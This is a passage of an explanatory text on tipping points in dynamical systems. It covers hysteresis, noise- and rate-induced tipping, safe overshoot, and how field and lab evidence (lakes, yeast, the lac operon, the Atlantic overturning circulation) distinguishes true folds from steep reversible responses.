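In a Schmitt trigger, the output can stay flipped after the input signal returns to its earlier value. Otto Schmitt devised this circuit in the 1930s while trying to imitate the nerve impulses of squid. An amplifier drives its output to one of two extremes, −4 or +4 volts in Morris's example, and a resistor feeds part of the output back to the amplifier's input. While the output is at −4 volts, the feedback pulls the input down, so the outside signal has to reach about +2 volts to flip the output to +4 volts. The feedback then pulls the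 input up, so the signal has to fall to about −2 volts to flip the output back.

The thresholds equal the output voltage times the ratio of two resistances. Morris uses 10 and 20 kilohms, which puts the thresholds at ±4 × 10/20 = ±2 volts, so noise that swings the signal by less than 4 volts in total cannot cause chatter. Replacing the 10-kilohm resistor with a 5-kilohm one would move the thresholds to ±1 volt.

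The two outputs correspond to two stable equilibria of a voltage inside the circuit, and each equilibrium disappears at its threshold, much as at a fold. But Morris's model represents the amplifier's response with three straight lines, so the stable and unstable equilibria meet at a sharp corner instead of a smooth bend. As a result, the stable state recovers from disturbances just as quickly near the threshold as it does farther away. A system can therefore have a hysteresis loop without the gradual slowing of recovery that precedes an ordinary fold.

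### Restoring an old state and keeping a new one

The width of the hysteresis loop determines how far the parameter must move back to restore the old state. In a detailed model of a shallow lake, *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* reports two stable states for phosphorus loads between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day. A lake that tips at 3.7 recovers only if the load is cut by about 65%, to 1.3. A load of 3, which was harmless while the lake was clear, is more than twice the level needed for recovery.

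Pushing the state directly can reduce how far the parameter must be turned back. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* points out that, between the two thresholds, a single strong disturbance such as mowing the water plants may flip a lake from one state to the other. The push has to carry the system past the dividing point between the states. For a cubic system in the upper state, the push must be 1.46 at λ = 0.3 but only 0.45 at λ = −0.3. A partial cut in the parameter, too small to restore the old state by itself, can therefore make the required push small enough to be practical.

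Another way to reverse the jump is to weaken the feedback that maintains the unwanted state, which Paige and colleagues recommend for damaged ecosystems. In the cubic with λ at −0.1, the upper state disappears once a falls from 1 to 0.41. The system drops to the lower state and stays there when a returns to 1. Paige and colleagues add that preventing a jump generally costs far less than reversing one, although the threshold is hard to locate beforehand.

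Someone who can observe the state and adjust λ continuously has still more freedom. In simulations of the noisy cubic, Griss Salas and King used a controller that had learned the system's behaviour from short runs. In 100 trials it brought x to within 2% of every target. It could even hold x at 0.2, an unstable equilibrium, if it reacted strongly enough, but with weaker reactions the system tipped away.

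The hysteresis loop is useful when someone wants a change to last. With a steep but reversible response, the new state lasts only as long as the stimulus. In the biochemical switch at f = 0.15, by contrast, keeping the molecule on takes less than a quarter of the stimulus that turned it on. *The stochastic behavior of a molecular switching circuit with feedback* explains that separate thresholds for turning on and off also protect the new state from a fluctuating signal, which would make a steep switch with a single threshold flip back and forth.

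The old state has the same protection, so a wide loop also makes the change harder to start. Raising λ before strengthening the feedback can help. When feedback is weak, at a = 0.1, raising λ just above 0.012 moves the cubic to its upper state. If a then rises to 1, λ can return to zero, and the system will stay in the upper state unless λ drops to −0.385.

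## Can a system jump before the threshold, or cross it and come back?

Every jump described so far happened at a fold or just past one, because the control parameter changed slowly and nothing else disturbed the system. If either condition fails, a system can jump while its stable state still exists. A system can also cross a fold and return without jumping if the parameter turns back soon enough.

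### Three ways to tip

Ashwin and colleagues classify tipping by its cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a change in conditions removes the stable state, as in the lake. The stable state still exists in the other two kinds. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances carry the system out of that state's basin. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state moves too fast for the system to follow.

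They show all three in one small climate model. Its state variable is the average temperature of the ocean surface, which rises when the planet absorbs more energy from sunlight than it gives off as heat. A warmer planet has less ice and reflects less sunlight, which warms it further (a positive feedback). The model has a warm stable state and a colder unstable one, below which the planet freezes over.

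- When the sun dims by 0.04% of its starting brightness each year, the two equilibria eventually meet and vanish, and the temperature collapses.
- When conditions stay constant but the temperature fluctuates at random, a run of cold fluctuations can push it below the unstable equilibrium.
- When the numbers describing the planet's reflectivity slide from one set of values to another, both equilibria exist throughout. At a rate of 0.18 per year the temperature strays from the stable state and comes back, but at 0.19 it never does.

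The first two kinds correspond to the earlier distinction between changing a system's conditions and displacing its state. But Paige and colleagues point out that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as part of the state.

### Random jumps before the fold

Suppose the normal form, dx/dt = r + x², stays at r = −a, a distance a before the fold, where the ridge is (4/3)a^(3/2) high. Now add random disturbances of strength D, defined so that they would spread x by about √(2Dt) in time t if nothing else acted on it. The mean time until the system escapes over the ridge is

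T ≈ (π/√a) · exp(4a^(3/2)/(3D)).

This is the Eyring–Kramers formula, which Herbert and Bouchet (2017) apply to the fold in *Predictability of escape for a stochastic saddle-node bifurcation*. The exponent is the height of the ridge divided by the strength of the noise, D. The factor in front comes from the curvature of the valley floor and the ridge top. The formula is reliable only when the ridge height is several times larger than D.

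With D = 0.02, it gives these values:

| Distance before the fold, a | Height of the ridge | Mean escape time | Chance of escape within 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.288 | 9.4 million | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 26,000 | 4% |
| 0.20 | 0.119 | 2,700 | 31% |
| 0.16 | 0.085 | 560 | 83% |

Lowering a from 0.25 to 0.16 shortens the mean escape time by a factor of almost 50. The unstable equilibrium is about seven standard deviations of the ordinary fluctuations from the stable one at a = 0.25, and about five at a = 0.16. Halving the noise intensity D at a = 0.25 lengthens the mean escape time from 26,000 units to about 109 million.

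In practice, therefore, a noisy system has no single threshold. The fold is still at r = 0, but most systems would jump before reaching it if the parameter stayed at each value for thousands of time units. Anyone setting a safe limit has to choose a time period and an acceptable risk. With D = 0.02, the risk at a = 0.25 is about 4% over 1,000 time units and about 63% over 26,000. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks*, a 2025 review of networks in biology and epidemiology, describes escape times and escape rates as popular measures of how likely a shift is.

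A long quiet period is also weak evidence of safety. While r is constant, the chance of escaping in the next time unit does not depend on how long the system has stayed. At a = 0.25, a tenth of systems escape within the first 2,800 units, and a system that has survived 50,000 units still has a one-in-ten chance of escaping in the next 2,800.

### Left behind by a moving state

Ashwin and colleagues explain rate-induced tipping with a shifted version of the normal form. With one constant set to 0.25, it is

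dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 0.25.

For every value of λ, there is a stable equilibrium at x = −λ − 0.5 and an unstable one at x = −λ + 0.5. Changing λ shifts both by the same amount, so they never get closer together. The stable one also never becomes less stable, so a chart of the equilibria against λ shows no threshold.

Suppose λ rises at a constant speed v. Measuring the state relative to the moving equilibria, with y = x + λ, gives

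dy/dt = y² + (v − 0.25).

This is the normal form again, with v − 0.25 in place of r. At v = 0.16 the system settles at y = −0.3, so it trails the stable equilibrium by 0.2 but keeps up with it. At v = 0.25 the trailing position disappears at a fold, and the system can no longer follow its stable state, even though that state is unchanged.

This happens because x, when it is between the two equilibria, can move towards the stable one at a speed of at most 0.25. If the stable equilibrium moves faster than that, the system falls further behind until the unstable equilibrium, which moves at the same speed as the stable one, overtakes it. The system then moves away by itself.

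The size of the change matters as well as its speed. At v = 0.26, the unstable equilibrium takes about 27 time units to overtake the system, by which time λ has risen by 7.1. If λ stops rising before then, the system recovers. At v = 1, a rise of 1.2 is enough to tip the system. A rise of less than 1, however sudden, never tips a system that starts at the stable equilibrium, because the starting point is still in the stable equilibrium's basin of attraction when the rise ends.

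If a disturbance has already moved the system from y = −0.5 to y = 0.3, the critical speed falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so a slower change can tip it.

Rate-induced tipping doesn't require a second stable state. Ashwin and colleagues give an example with a fast and a slow variable and only one equilibrium. The system returns to that equilibrium from any starting point if the parameter is fixed, but departs from it abruptly when the parameter drifts too fast. They compare this to the "compost bomb", in which soil that warms too quickly begins to heat itself.

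### Late jumps on a moving parameter

The sweeps of the cubic showed that a moving parameter also delays the jump at a fold, and the normal form gives the size of the delay. Suppose r rises through the fold at speed v, so that r = vt and dx/dt = vt + x². Writing t = v^(−1/3)s and x = v^(1/3)z removes the speed from the equation:

dz/ds = s + z².

Every ramp is thus the same curve on a different scale. Its solution involves the Airy function, a standard function of mathematical physics, and runs to infinity at s ≈ 2.338. Since r = v^(2/3)s, the jump comes at

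r ≈ 2.34 · v^(2/3).

At v = 0.001 the system runs away at r ≈ 0.023, about 23 time units after crossing the fold. According to the solution in *Scaling law for the slow flow of an unstable mechanical system* (2025), x is still at −0.073 when r passes zero, and it does not reach zero until r is about 0.010. With a slower ramp, the system jumps at a value of r closer to the fold but takes longer to reach it. Using the value of r at the jump as the threshold therefore overestimates the threshold, and the error is larger for faster ramps.

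Noise has the opposite effect, making the system tend to jump earlier. Herbert and Bouchet show that which effect dominates depends on a single number, which in the normal form is D/v, the noise strength divided by the ramp speed. When D/v is small, the system jumps after the fold, much as it would without noise. In their simulations, the average jump came before the fold once D/v exceeded about 4. With D = 0.02, this happens for any ramp slower than about 0.005 per unit of time.

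When D/v is large, adding up the escape rate along the ramp gives the chance that the system has already jumped by the time it is a distance a from the fold:

P = 1 − exp[−(D/(2πv)) · exp(−4a^(3/2)/(3D))].

For D = 0.02 and v = 0.0002, half the jumps happen more than 0.13 before the fold, and about four in five happen between 0.18 and 0.09 before it. Without noise, the system would jump 0.008 after the fold on the same ramp. If the ramp is ten times slower, half the jumps happen more than 0.19 before the fold, because the system spends more time at each distance and has more chances to escape. Slowing a change down therefore doesn't protect against noise-induced tipping if the parameter will reach the fold anyway. The timing of a jump is easier to predict during a ramp than at constant r, because the jumps cluster around one value of r.

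These results assume that the noise acts on the state. In *The dynamic saddle-node bifurcation with noise on the slow variable*, a study of devices that damp unwanted vibrations, Bergeot, Berglund and Zogheib (2025) add the noise to the parameter instead, so that r rises in an irregular random walk. This makes the jump come slightly later on average. When the noise is weak, the delay is much smaller than the variation between runs, so an individual jump is almost as likely to come early as late.

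### Crossing the fold and turning back

Because the jump takes time, a parameter can exceed the threshold briefly without tipping the system. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how briefly. Near its peak, any smooth excursion of the parameter looks like a parabola, so let r = R − ct², where R is the greatest height above the threshold. The normal form becomes

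dx/dt = R − ct² + x².

The straight line x = √c·t is a solution when R = √c, because its speed is √c and the two squared terms on the right-hand side cancel, leaving R. The line follows the stable equilibrium, close to −√c·|t|, long before the peak and the unstable one, close to +√c·t, long after it. R = √c is therefore the borderline case. If R is smaller, the system drops back to the stable equilibrium, and if R is larger, x grows without bound.

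The parameter is above zero between t = −√(R/c) and t = √(R/c), a total time of T = 2√(R/c). Replacing c by 4R/T² turns the condition R < √c into

R · T² < 4.

An excursion that peaks at R = 0.01 can stay above the threshold for up to 20 time units without tipping the system, and one that peaks at 0.04 for up to 10. This limit is closely related to the time the system takes to pass the ghost of the vanished equilibrium. At a constant r = R that passage takes π/√R, and the longest safe excursion lasts 2/√R, about 64% as long.

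The same limit applies when someone wants the system to jump. A temporary push, such as a price cut meant to keep people using an AI product afterward, has to be large or long enough to exceed that limit.

For other systems near a fold, Ritchie and colleagues give the condition as

d · R · T² < 16,

where d is the square of the recovery rate divided by the remaining distance to the threshold, measured close to the fold. In the normal form d is 4. In the lake it is about 13.8, so an inflow that peaks 0.01 above the threshold is safe for about 11 time units.

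An observer who knows where the threshold is can estimate d without a model, because d depends only on the recovery rate and the distance to the threshold. But the observer must measure them near the threshold. At an inflow of 0.53, which is too far away, the lake's recovery rate of 0.90 and its distance of 0.13 give d ≈ 6.2. With that value, the condition would appear to allow 16 time units past the threshold, but the lake would tip if it stayed there that long.

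Ritchie and colleagues tested the law on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. Warm land draws in moist sea air, the moisture falls as rain, and condensation releases heat that warms the land further. Haze weakens this loop by reflecting more sunlight. In the model, the monsoon shuts down when the reflected share of sunlight rises from its present 0.47 to beyond about 0.53. The monsoon survived when the share peaked 0.005 above the threshold, provided it stayed above the threshold for less than about 30 years. When the peak was four times as far above the threshold, at 0.02, the limit fell to about 15 years, as the law predicts. The researchers present these figures to illustrate the law, not to guide policy.

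Noise blurs this boundary too. The inverse-square law still separates safe from unsafe excursions when the noise is weak, but under strong noise the system almost certainly tips, possibly without reaching the fold. Ritchie and colleagues found that, at intermediate noise levels, excursions with the same probability of tipping follow an inverse-square curve over part of the range.

The longer the excursion, the weaker the noise has to be. Rescaling the normal form shows that, for an excursion of length T near the borderline, noise starts to matter when D approaches roughly 8/T³. This is 0.008 for an excursion of 10 time units and 0.001 for one of 20. A long, low overshoot can therefore be as safe as a short, high one when there is no noise, but far more vulnerable when there is.

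### When one system pushes another over its fold

Another system's collapse can also cause an overshoot. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, consider a slow system that, while tipping, temporarily pushes a faster one past its own fold. Their examples are the Greenland ice sheet acting on the Atlantic's overturning circulation, and that circulation acting on the Amazon rainforest.

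Whether the slow system's collapse tips the fast one depends on whether the fast system responds to the slow system's rate of change or to its state. Meltwater flows into the Atlantic in proportion to how fast the ice sheet is shrinking, so it arrives as a pulse, which is weaker when the collapse is slower. The coupling strength needed to tip the fast system is then inversely proportional to the slow system's speed. If the fast system instead responds to the slow system's state, a slower collapse does not weaken the effect, and the coupling strength needed approaches a fixed value.

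In their basic example of the first kind, when the slow system runs at one-twentieth of the fast one's speed, the formula gives no overshoot at coupling strengths below 1, a safe overshoot between 1 and about 1.31, and tipping above that. If the slow system runs at half that speed, safe overshoot occurs between 2 and about 2.29. In both cases, the fast system crosses its fold and survives only within a fairly narrow range of coupling strengths, so most of the protection from the slower speed comes from the weaker pulse.

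### Steering a system back

After a crossing, reversing the parameter rescues the system only if the state has not yet passed the point where the unstable equilibrium reappears. In the ramp with v = 0.001, suddenly resetting r to −0.01 makes the unstable equilibrium reappear at x = 0.1. The system passes that value about 16 time units after crossing the fold, so the reset works until then. Resetting r to −1, a hundred times as far below the threshold, puts the unstable equilibrium at x = 1 but extends the deadline by only 6 time units, to about 22.

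Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk (2026), in *Optimal Control of Nonautonomous Saddle Node Bifurcations*, ask how to rescue such a system at the lowest cost. With the signs arranged as in the normal form above, their equation is

dx/dt = −b + p(t) − u(t) + x².

Here b is the initial safety margin, p is a temporary push that would tip the system, and u is the control that counteracts it. The penalty for using control is u squared, added up over time, so it grows disproportionately with stronger interventions.

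Any pattern of net push, p − u, that can tip the system provably has exactly one critical speed, at least if the system starts on the stable side of the midpoint between the two equilibria. If the pattern runs faster than that, it ends before the system escapes, and if it runs more slowly, the system tips. At exactly the critical speed, the system ends up on the unstable equilibrium.

The rescue that uses the least control effort also always ends on the unstable equilibrium. If a control brought the system back to its stable state, a slightly weaker one would too, so the first did not use the least effort. This leaves no margin for noise. In a real system, even slight noise would push the state off the unstable equilibrium, and about half the time the system would fail to return to its stable state. A practical method would therefore have to use somewhat more than the minimum effort.

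Finding the optimal control takes a numerical search, so Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk derive a simpler rule for pushes that only destabilise the system. Between the two equilibria, the system naturally moves towards the stable one. It is therefore safe if the total push left uncancelled is no more than the distance from its starting point to the unstable equilibrium. The rule caps the control, which cancels the whole push when the push is below the cap and an amount equal to the cap when the push is above it.

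In four test cases the rule took less than 0.0003 seconds, compared with 1.4 to 7.6 seconds for a standard numerical solver. Its control cost was about 4% higher than the solver's in the best case and about 2.7 times as high in the worst. The rule did best against a short, sharp push, because it ignores any recovery in the system during the push.

The rule uses more control than necessary against a long, weak push. With b = 0.3, the setting in the tests, a constant push of 0.5 takes 3.96 time units to carry the system from the stable equilibrium to the unstable one. If the push lasts 4 units, a very small control is enough to prevent tipping, but the rule cancels 0.23 of the push for the whole period. The rule's speed is still useful when someone has to recalculate the control often, for example when the size of the push is uncertain. The theory does not yet cover noise or systems with several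 variables, which Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk leave to later work.

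## How can a vanished equilibrium be told from a steep but reversible response?

A lake that turns murky within a few years may have crossed a fold, or it may be following a steep but reversible curve, as in the lake equation with an exponent of 3. To tell the two apart, an observer needs to know what the lake would do from a different starting point, or if the inflow fell again.

The table lists the main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

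| Evidence | What it supports | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| An abrupt change in a record | Something changed quickly | A jump in the outside condition, a steep reversible response, a nonlinear measure |
| Two-peaked outcomes at one parameter value | Two groups of states | Unrecorded differences between sites |
| Different end states from different starts | Bistability at that parameter value | Very slow transients, hidden differences in conditions |
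| Different thresholds in slow sweeps up and down | Hysteresis | Lag, if the sweep is too fast |
| A directly mapped unstable state | A dividing point between two basins and, if it meets the stable state as the parameter changes, a fold | A hidden variable that shifts the apparent dividing point |

### Jumps and double peaks

An abrupt change is weak evidence of a vanished equilibrium because it can come from outside the system. If a sewage works starts discharging into a lake, the phosphorus level jumps even if the lake doesn't recycle phosphorus and the level only follows the inflow. Comparing the phosphorus record with a record of the inflow can rule out this explanation, because at a fold the state changes a great deal while the outside condition hardly changes.

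The choice of measure can also create a jump. Suppose a lake's average phosphorus level rises steadily, daily readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.02, and officials close the beach whenever a reading exceeds 0.60. At an average of 0.56, they close it on about 2% of days, and at 0.64, on about 98%. Phosphorus has risen by just 14%, but anyone who looked only at the closures would think the lake had tipped.

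Observations of many systems under the same conditions provide better evidence than a record of one. If the systems cluster around two values, with few in between, each cluster may be a stable state. Tropical tree cover follows this pattern in regions with intermediate rainfall, where, as Paige and colleagues describe, satellite data show mostly open savanna or closed forest. Fire could explain the pattern, since grass carries fires that keep trees sparse, while dense forest suppresses the grass. Critics reply that differences in conditions between places could produce the same pattern without bistability.

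The lake equation illustrates the critics' point. Suppose someone surveys many lakes that follow the equation with an exponent of 3. The lakes' inflows are spread evenly from 0.34 to 0.73, but the surveyor doesn't know them. Because the phosphorus level rises steeply in the middle of that range, few lakes have intermediate levels, and only about a quarter as many lie near a level of 0.8 as near 1.5. The survey data therefore form two clusters, even though no lake has more than one stable state.

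Bistable systems can also fail to produce two peaks. At an inflow of 0.53, the clear and murky states of the original lake equation are 0.95 apart. Suppose half the lakes are in each state, and measurement errors and differences between lakes add the same bell-shaped spread to both groups. The two peaks merge into one when the standard deviation of that spread exceeds half the distance between the two states, or about 0.48.

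Ecologists often survey many sites at one moment because they can't watch one site for centuries. Paige and colleagues point out that this works only if the sites include both basins of attraction and each site has had time to settle. Some researchers think that seaweed can replace coral as a second stable state on reefs, but reefs may not meet the second condition because disturbances probably keep them from reaching equilibrium.

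### Different starts, and the state in between

Experimenters can hold conditions constant, start the system from different states and check whether the different outcomes last. In 1974 the ecologist Sutherland concluded from communities of organisms on underwater surfaces that multiple stable points were "an undeniable reality". According to Paige and colleagues, Sutherland could not replicate the results.

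The experiment also has to run long enough. Just past the fold, a lake can stay near its former clear equilibrium for 170 time units or more. An experimenter who started one lake clear and another murky, and stopped after 100 units, would see two apparently stable states when only one exists.

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) describes a controlled experiment of this kind on budding yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose (table sugar) outside the cell, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours have broken down. The growth rate per cell is therefore about 40% higher at intermediate densities than at low ones, which provides the positive feedback.

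Every day, the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium. The control parameter was the dilution factor. At a factor of 750, they transferred one part in 750, so a population had to multiply 750-fold in a day to maintain its density.

The experimenters started cultures at a wide range of densities and followed them for six days. To find the equilibria, they divided each day's density by the previous day's and looked for densities at which the ratio was 1. At a dilution factor of 750, there were two equilibria. Populations moved back towards the higher one and away from the lower one. Some replicate cultures that started near the lower one survived, and others died out.

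The researchers repeated this at eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, populations always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, the outcome depended on the starting density, and at higher factors populations always collapsed. As the factor rose, the stable density fell and the unstable density rose until they met. This is about as direct as evidence for a fold can be, because the researchers located both equilibria that disappear.

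At the lower end of the bistable range, the extinct state loses its stability but does not vanish, so this end is not a fold. A flask without cells stays empty at any dilution factor, so extinction is always an equilibrium, like the empty habitat in the transcritical bifurcation. A few cells could grow into a large population at a factor of 250 but not at 500, so the change in stability must occur somewhere between those factors. If a population collapsed just above 1,600 and left a few survivors, the factor would therefore have to fall to a third of that value or less for it to recover.

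Dai and colleagues also tested the basins of attraction by exposing populations to 30 grams of salt per litre for one day, at dilution factors from 250 to 825. Populations at the lower factors recovered, and those at the higher ones went extinct, even though 825 is only about half the factor at which the stable state disappears. If they had seen only the extinctions, they could easily have placed the fold at far too low a dilution factor.

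A population can also die out without a fold. Dai and colleagues note that water fleas exposed to a worsening environment in an earlier experiment probably died out through a transcritical bifurcation. Jeff Gore, whose laboratory ran the yeast experiment, told MIT News that a fold is a reasonable explanation for sudden changes in the wild, but that it is "very hard to prove that this is happening".

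### Separate thresholds in bacteria

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* takes up lactose by switching on a group of genes, the lac operon, one of which makes a pump that brings the sugar into the cell. The incoming sugar disables a repressor that would otherwise keep the genes off, so the cell makes more pumps and takes in more sugar. Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues measured this feedback loop in *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli* (2004). They used TMG, a chemical that resembles lactose but can't be digested by the cells, and added a gene that made cells glow green when the operon was on.

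Researchers grew some bacteria with the lac operon fully on and others with it off, then moved both groups into media with various concentrations of TMG. After another 20 hours of growth, they measured the brightness of about 1,000 cells in each culture. Cells whose operon was initially off needed more than 30 micromolar TMG to switch it on, while cells whose operon was initially on kept it on unless the concentration was below 3 micromolar. Because each culture's TMG concentration was held constant, a changing concentration could not have caused this tenfold gap.

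Between the thresholds, individual cells were either dark or more than 100 times brighter. Near a threshold, random events inside the cells made a growing share of them switch, so the average brightness of a culture changed smoothly. Measuring only averages would have missed the jump between the two states.

The researchers then made the same circuit respond steeply but reversibly by inserting extra pieces of DNA that bound the repressor, leaving less of it to act on the genes. The repression factor in the table is the ratio of the genes' activity with no working repressor to their activity with all of the repressor working. The researchers' model predicted that bistability would disappear below a factor of 9.

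| Extra DNA copies per cell | Repression factor | Response to rising TMG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | Jump, with hysteresis |
| About 4 | 50 | Jump, with hysteresis |
| About 25 | 5 | Steep but continuous |

In the strain with 25 copies, roughly doubling the TMG took the average brightness from 10% to 90% of its full range. On a graph of averages, that could look like a tipping point, but individual cells moved through intermediate levels of brightness, which cells of the original strain never did. The positive feedback still made the response steeper, but it was no longer strong enough to create a second stable state.

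Even this well-studied switch is bistable only under some conditions. *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli* (2007) reviews early and more recent experiments, neither of which showed bistability in *E. coli* growing on lactose alone. With a mixture of lactose and glucose, bistability appeared in the early experiments but not in the later ones. A demonstration with TMG therefore doesn't establish that the bacteria have two stable states when they feed on natural sugars.

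### The dispute over shallow lakes

Shallow lakes are the best-known natural example of alternative stable states. Paige and colleagues judge that fieldwork in northern Europe and North America generally supports the theory, but they cite researchers who attribute the observed shifts to slow transients or outside disturbances. One review of 135 freshwater regime shifts reported in the literature found that very few met strict criteria.

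Davidson and Sayer argue that alternative states are not needed to explain how lakes respond to nutrients. Their evidence includes a 2023 analysis of 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and North America, with 2,986 summer averages of nutrients and chlorophyll, a green pigment that indicates the amount of algae. Data from single summers were widely scattered, which is compatible with either view. The researchers then averaged each lake's data over three or five years. If the lakes had two stable states, averaging should have made the two groups more distinct, but the lakes moved closer to a single line. With five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll, and the distribution had no second peak.

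This is strong evidence that most shallow lakes don't have two widely separated states, but weaker evidence that none do. Only 99 lakes had enough data for five-year averages. The researchers checked their method on simulated lakes, but in the main simulation the murky state had more than three times as much chlorophyll as the clear one, and both states existed at every nutrient level. In fold models, both exist only in a middle range. When the researchers restricted the real data to such a range, they again found no sign of two groups, but only 27 lakes had five-year averages, which they acknowledged made conclusions harder to draw.

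Removing fish is a more direct test because it changes a lake's state without changing its nutrient supply. With fewer fish to eat them, tiny animals multiply and graze down the algae, and this has cleared many murky lakes. If clear water were stable at that nutrient level, the lakes should stay clear. But where nutrient levels stayed high, lakes typically became murky again over 5 to 10 years. This is evidence against a stable clear state in those lakes, although they may have had too many nutrients to be in the bistable range.

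Davidson and Sayer also report that sediment records from three lakes show decades of gradual biological change before the loss of the water plants, with no clear sign of a sudden shift. The lake equation remains a good illustration of a fold, but a particular lake may not have the equation's two states.

### Looking for thresholds in thousands of experiments

In 2020 a group of ecologists asked whether thresholds are common in ecosystems. They combined 36 meta-analyses with a total of 4,601 measured responses to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed with the strength of the pressure. The spread of the responses changed significantly in 8, but only 3 of these changes fit a new kind of response above a threshold. None of the 36 had two peaks in its distribution of responses.

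The ecologists concluded that thresholds are too hard to detect to be a sound basis for environmental policy. Their result is much weaker evidence that thresholds don't exist, because when they simulated systems with thresholds, moderate noise was enough to hide the two peaks. Differences between systems made detection even harder, since the average over many lakes rises gradually if every lake jumps at a different inflow.

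Four other researchers replied in 2021 that pooled data could not overturn the evidence from individual ecosystems, and that ignoring partial evidence of a threshold could lead to irreversible damage. The original group answered that researchers who look for a threshold and find none are unlikely to publish a separate paper about it. A list of published cases therefore can't be used to estimate how common thresholds are. The group also warned that limits tend to become targets, as when officials set fishing quotas near the top of the recommended range.

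Another difficulty is that the pooled experiments rarely lasted longer than tens of generations of the organisms involved. *Special feature*, an overview of research on long-term ecological records, points to several past ecosystem reorganisations that short experiments would miss. But these followed changes in outside conditions, so they don't by themselves show that a stable state disappeared. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* attributes the conflicting conclusions partly to differences in scale and method, for example between field studies and laboratory experiments. A claim about one system needs tests on that system, however common or rare thresholds are in general.

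### The Atlantic overturning circulation

Nobody can run such tests on the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Oceanographers measure its flow in sverdrups (1 Sv is a million cubic metres per second). The water sinks in the north because it is cold and salty. Extra fresh water there weakens the circulation. The weaker circulation carries less salt north, which makes the northern water fresher still.

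Henry Stommel built the first model of this feedback in 1961, with two connected boxes of water. If the temperature difference between the boxes stays constant, the model reduces, in suitable units, to

dy/dt = F − |1 − y|·y.

Here F is the supply of fresh water, y is the share of the temperature effect that the salt difference cancels, and 1 − y is the flow. At F = 0.2 there are two stable equilibria, one with a strong flow of 0.72 and one with a weak reversed flow of −0.17, and an unstable equilibrium with a flow of 0.28. The strong flow disappears at a fold when F reaches 0.25 and does not return until F has fallen to zero.

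A model this simple has a threshold because it contains little besides the salt feedback. More detailed climate models include other processes, some of which stabilise the circulation and might have removed the threshold. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2023) tested this in *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model* with a 4,400-year simulation. They slowly increased the fresh water entering the North Atlantic to 0.66 Sv over the first 2,200 years, then reduced it to zero at the same rate.

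The circulation weakened from about 17 Sv to about 10 Sv before collapsing at a freshwater input of about 0.5 Sv. It then dropped to about 2 Sv within a century, while the input changed by only about 0.03 Sv. When the input was lowered again, the strong circulation did not return until the input reached about 0.1 Sv. Similar loops had already appeared in simpler climate models.

Even with such a slow sweep, lag could account for part of the loop. Van Westen and Dijkstra expected the circulation to recover at about 0.3 Sv, based on studies of simpler models. A weak circulation restarted near that value, but the full recovery came about 700 years later. They attribute most of this delay to sea ice, which covered the places where water would otherwise have cooled and sunk. To separate lag from bistability, *The Role of Sea-ice Processes on the Probability of AMOC Transitions* (2024) started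 new runs from both arms of the loop, at 0.18 and 0.45 Sv, and held the freshwater input constant. If the gap between the arms were due only to lag, runs with the same input would drift to the same state.

In *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability* (2026), Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues located the unstable state in a detailed ocean model. They began with two ocean states, one with a strong circulation of about 21 Sv and one with none. They averaged the two and ran the model from that intermediate state to see which basin of attraction it lay in. By repeating this, they found two nearly identical states on opposite sides of the boundary between the basins, with circulations of 7.6 and 7.2 Sv. Both weakened to below 4 Sv within five years, but one eventually recovered and the other collapsed.

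Whenever two such runs drifted too far apart, the researchers averaged them again to stay close to the boundary. After about 1,050 simulated years, the circulation settled near 3.2 Sv. When they let the runs continue uncorrected for 750 years, one approached the strong state and the other the collapsed state.

The strength of the circulation is a poor guide to whether it has tipped, since it can fall below 4 Sv and still recover. The unstable state has its own salinity pattern and is not simply halfway between the stable states. But Börner and colleagues held sea ice fixed, left out the atmosphere's response to the ocean, and mapped the unstable state at only one freshwater input. The yeast experiment went further by tracking the unstable state as it approached the stable one.

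There may also be more than two stable states. In 2.75 million years of simulations with an ocean model, *Multistability and Intermediate Tipping of the Atlantic Ocean Circulation* (2023) found several abrupt shifts between circulation states well before full collapse. If the real ocean behaves like this, a sudden change in the circulation would not necessarily mean it is collapsing.

Evidence from the real ocean is much less direct. *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Dijkstra, van Westen and colleagues, 2026) cites reconstructions in which the circulation has weakened by about 15% since the middle of the twentieth century. That weakening could be a reversible response or an approach to a fold. During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by more than 10°C, much faster than it later cooled. This fits the sweep by van Westen and Dijkstra,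 in which the circulation recovered about six times faster than it collapsed, but abrupt changes in a record are still indirect evidence.

The models provide much better evidence that a bistable range exists than about where it lies. Van Westen and Dijkstra acknowledge that their model's freshwater balance has errors and that correcting them would probably move both thresholds to much lower inputs. According to *Conservation Constraints and Distributed Advective Memory in a Reduced Model* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether today's ocean is in the bistable range, which also limits any forecast of when it might tip.

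### A checklist for any claimed case

Five questions help to judge a claim that some system has tipped, or could tip, at a fold with hysteresis.

1. **Was there a stable prior state?** The system should have recovered from small disturbances before the jump. If it was already drifting, there may have been no equilibrium to lose.
2. **What is the feedback?** Someone should be able to name each link in the loop and show that the loop is strong enough. The best evidence comes from weakening it, as Ozbudak and colleagues did, and finding that the jump disappears.
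3. **Is there a second stable state?** The new state should persist under constant conditions for much longer than the system's slowest process takes. Clear water that lasts for five years after the removal of fish does not meet this standard.
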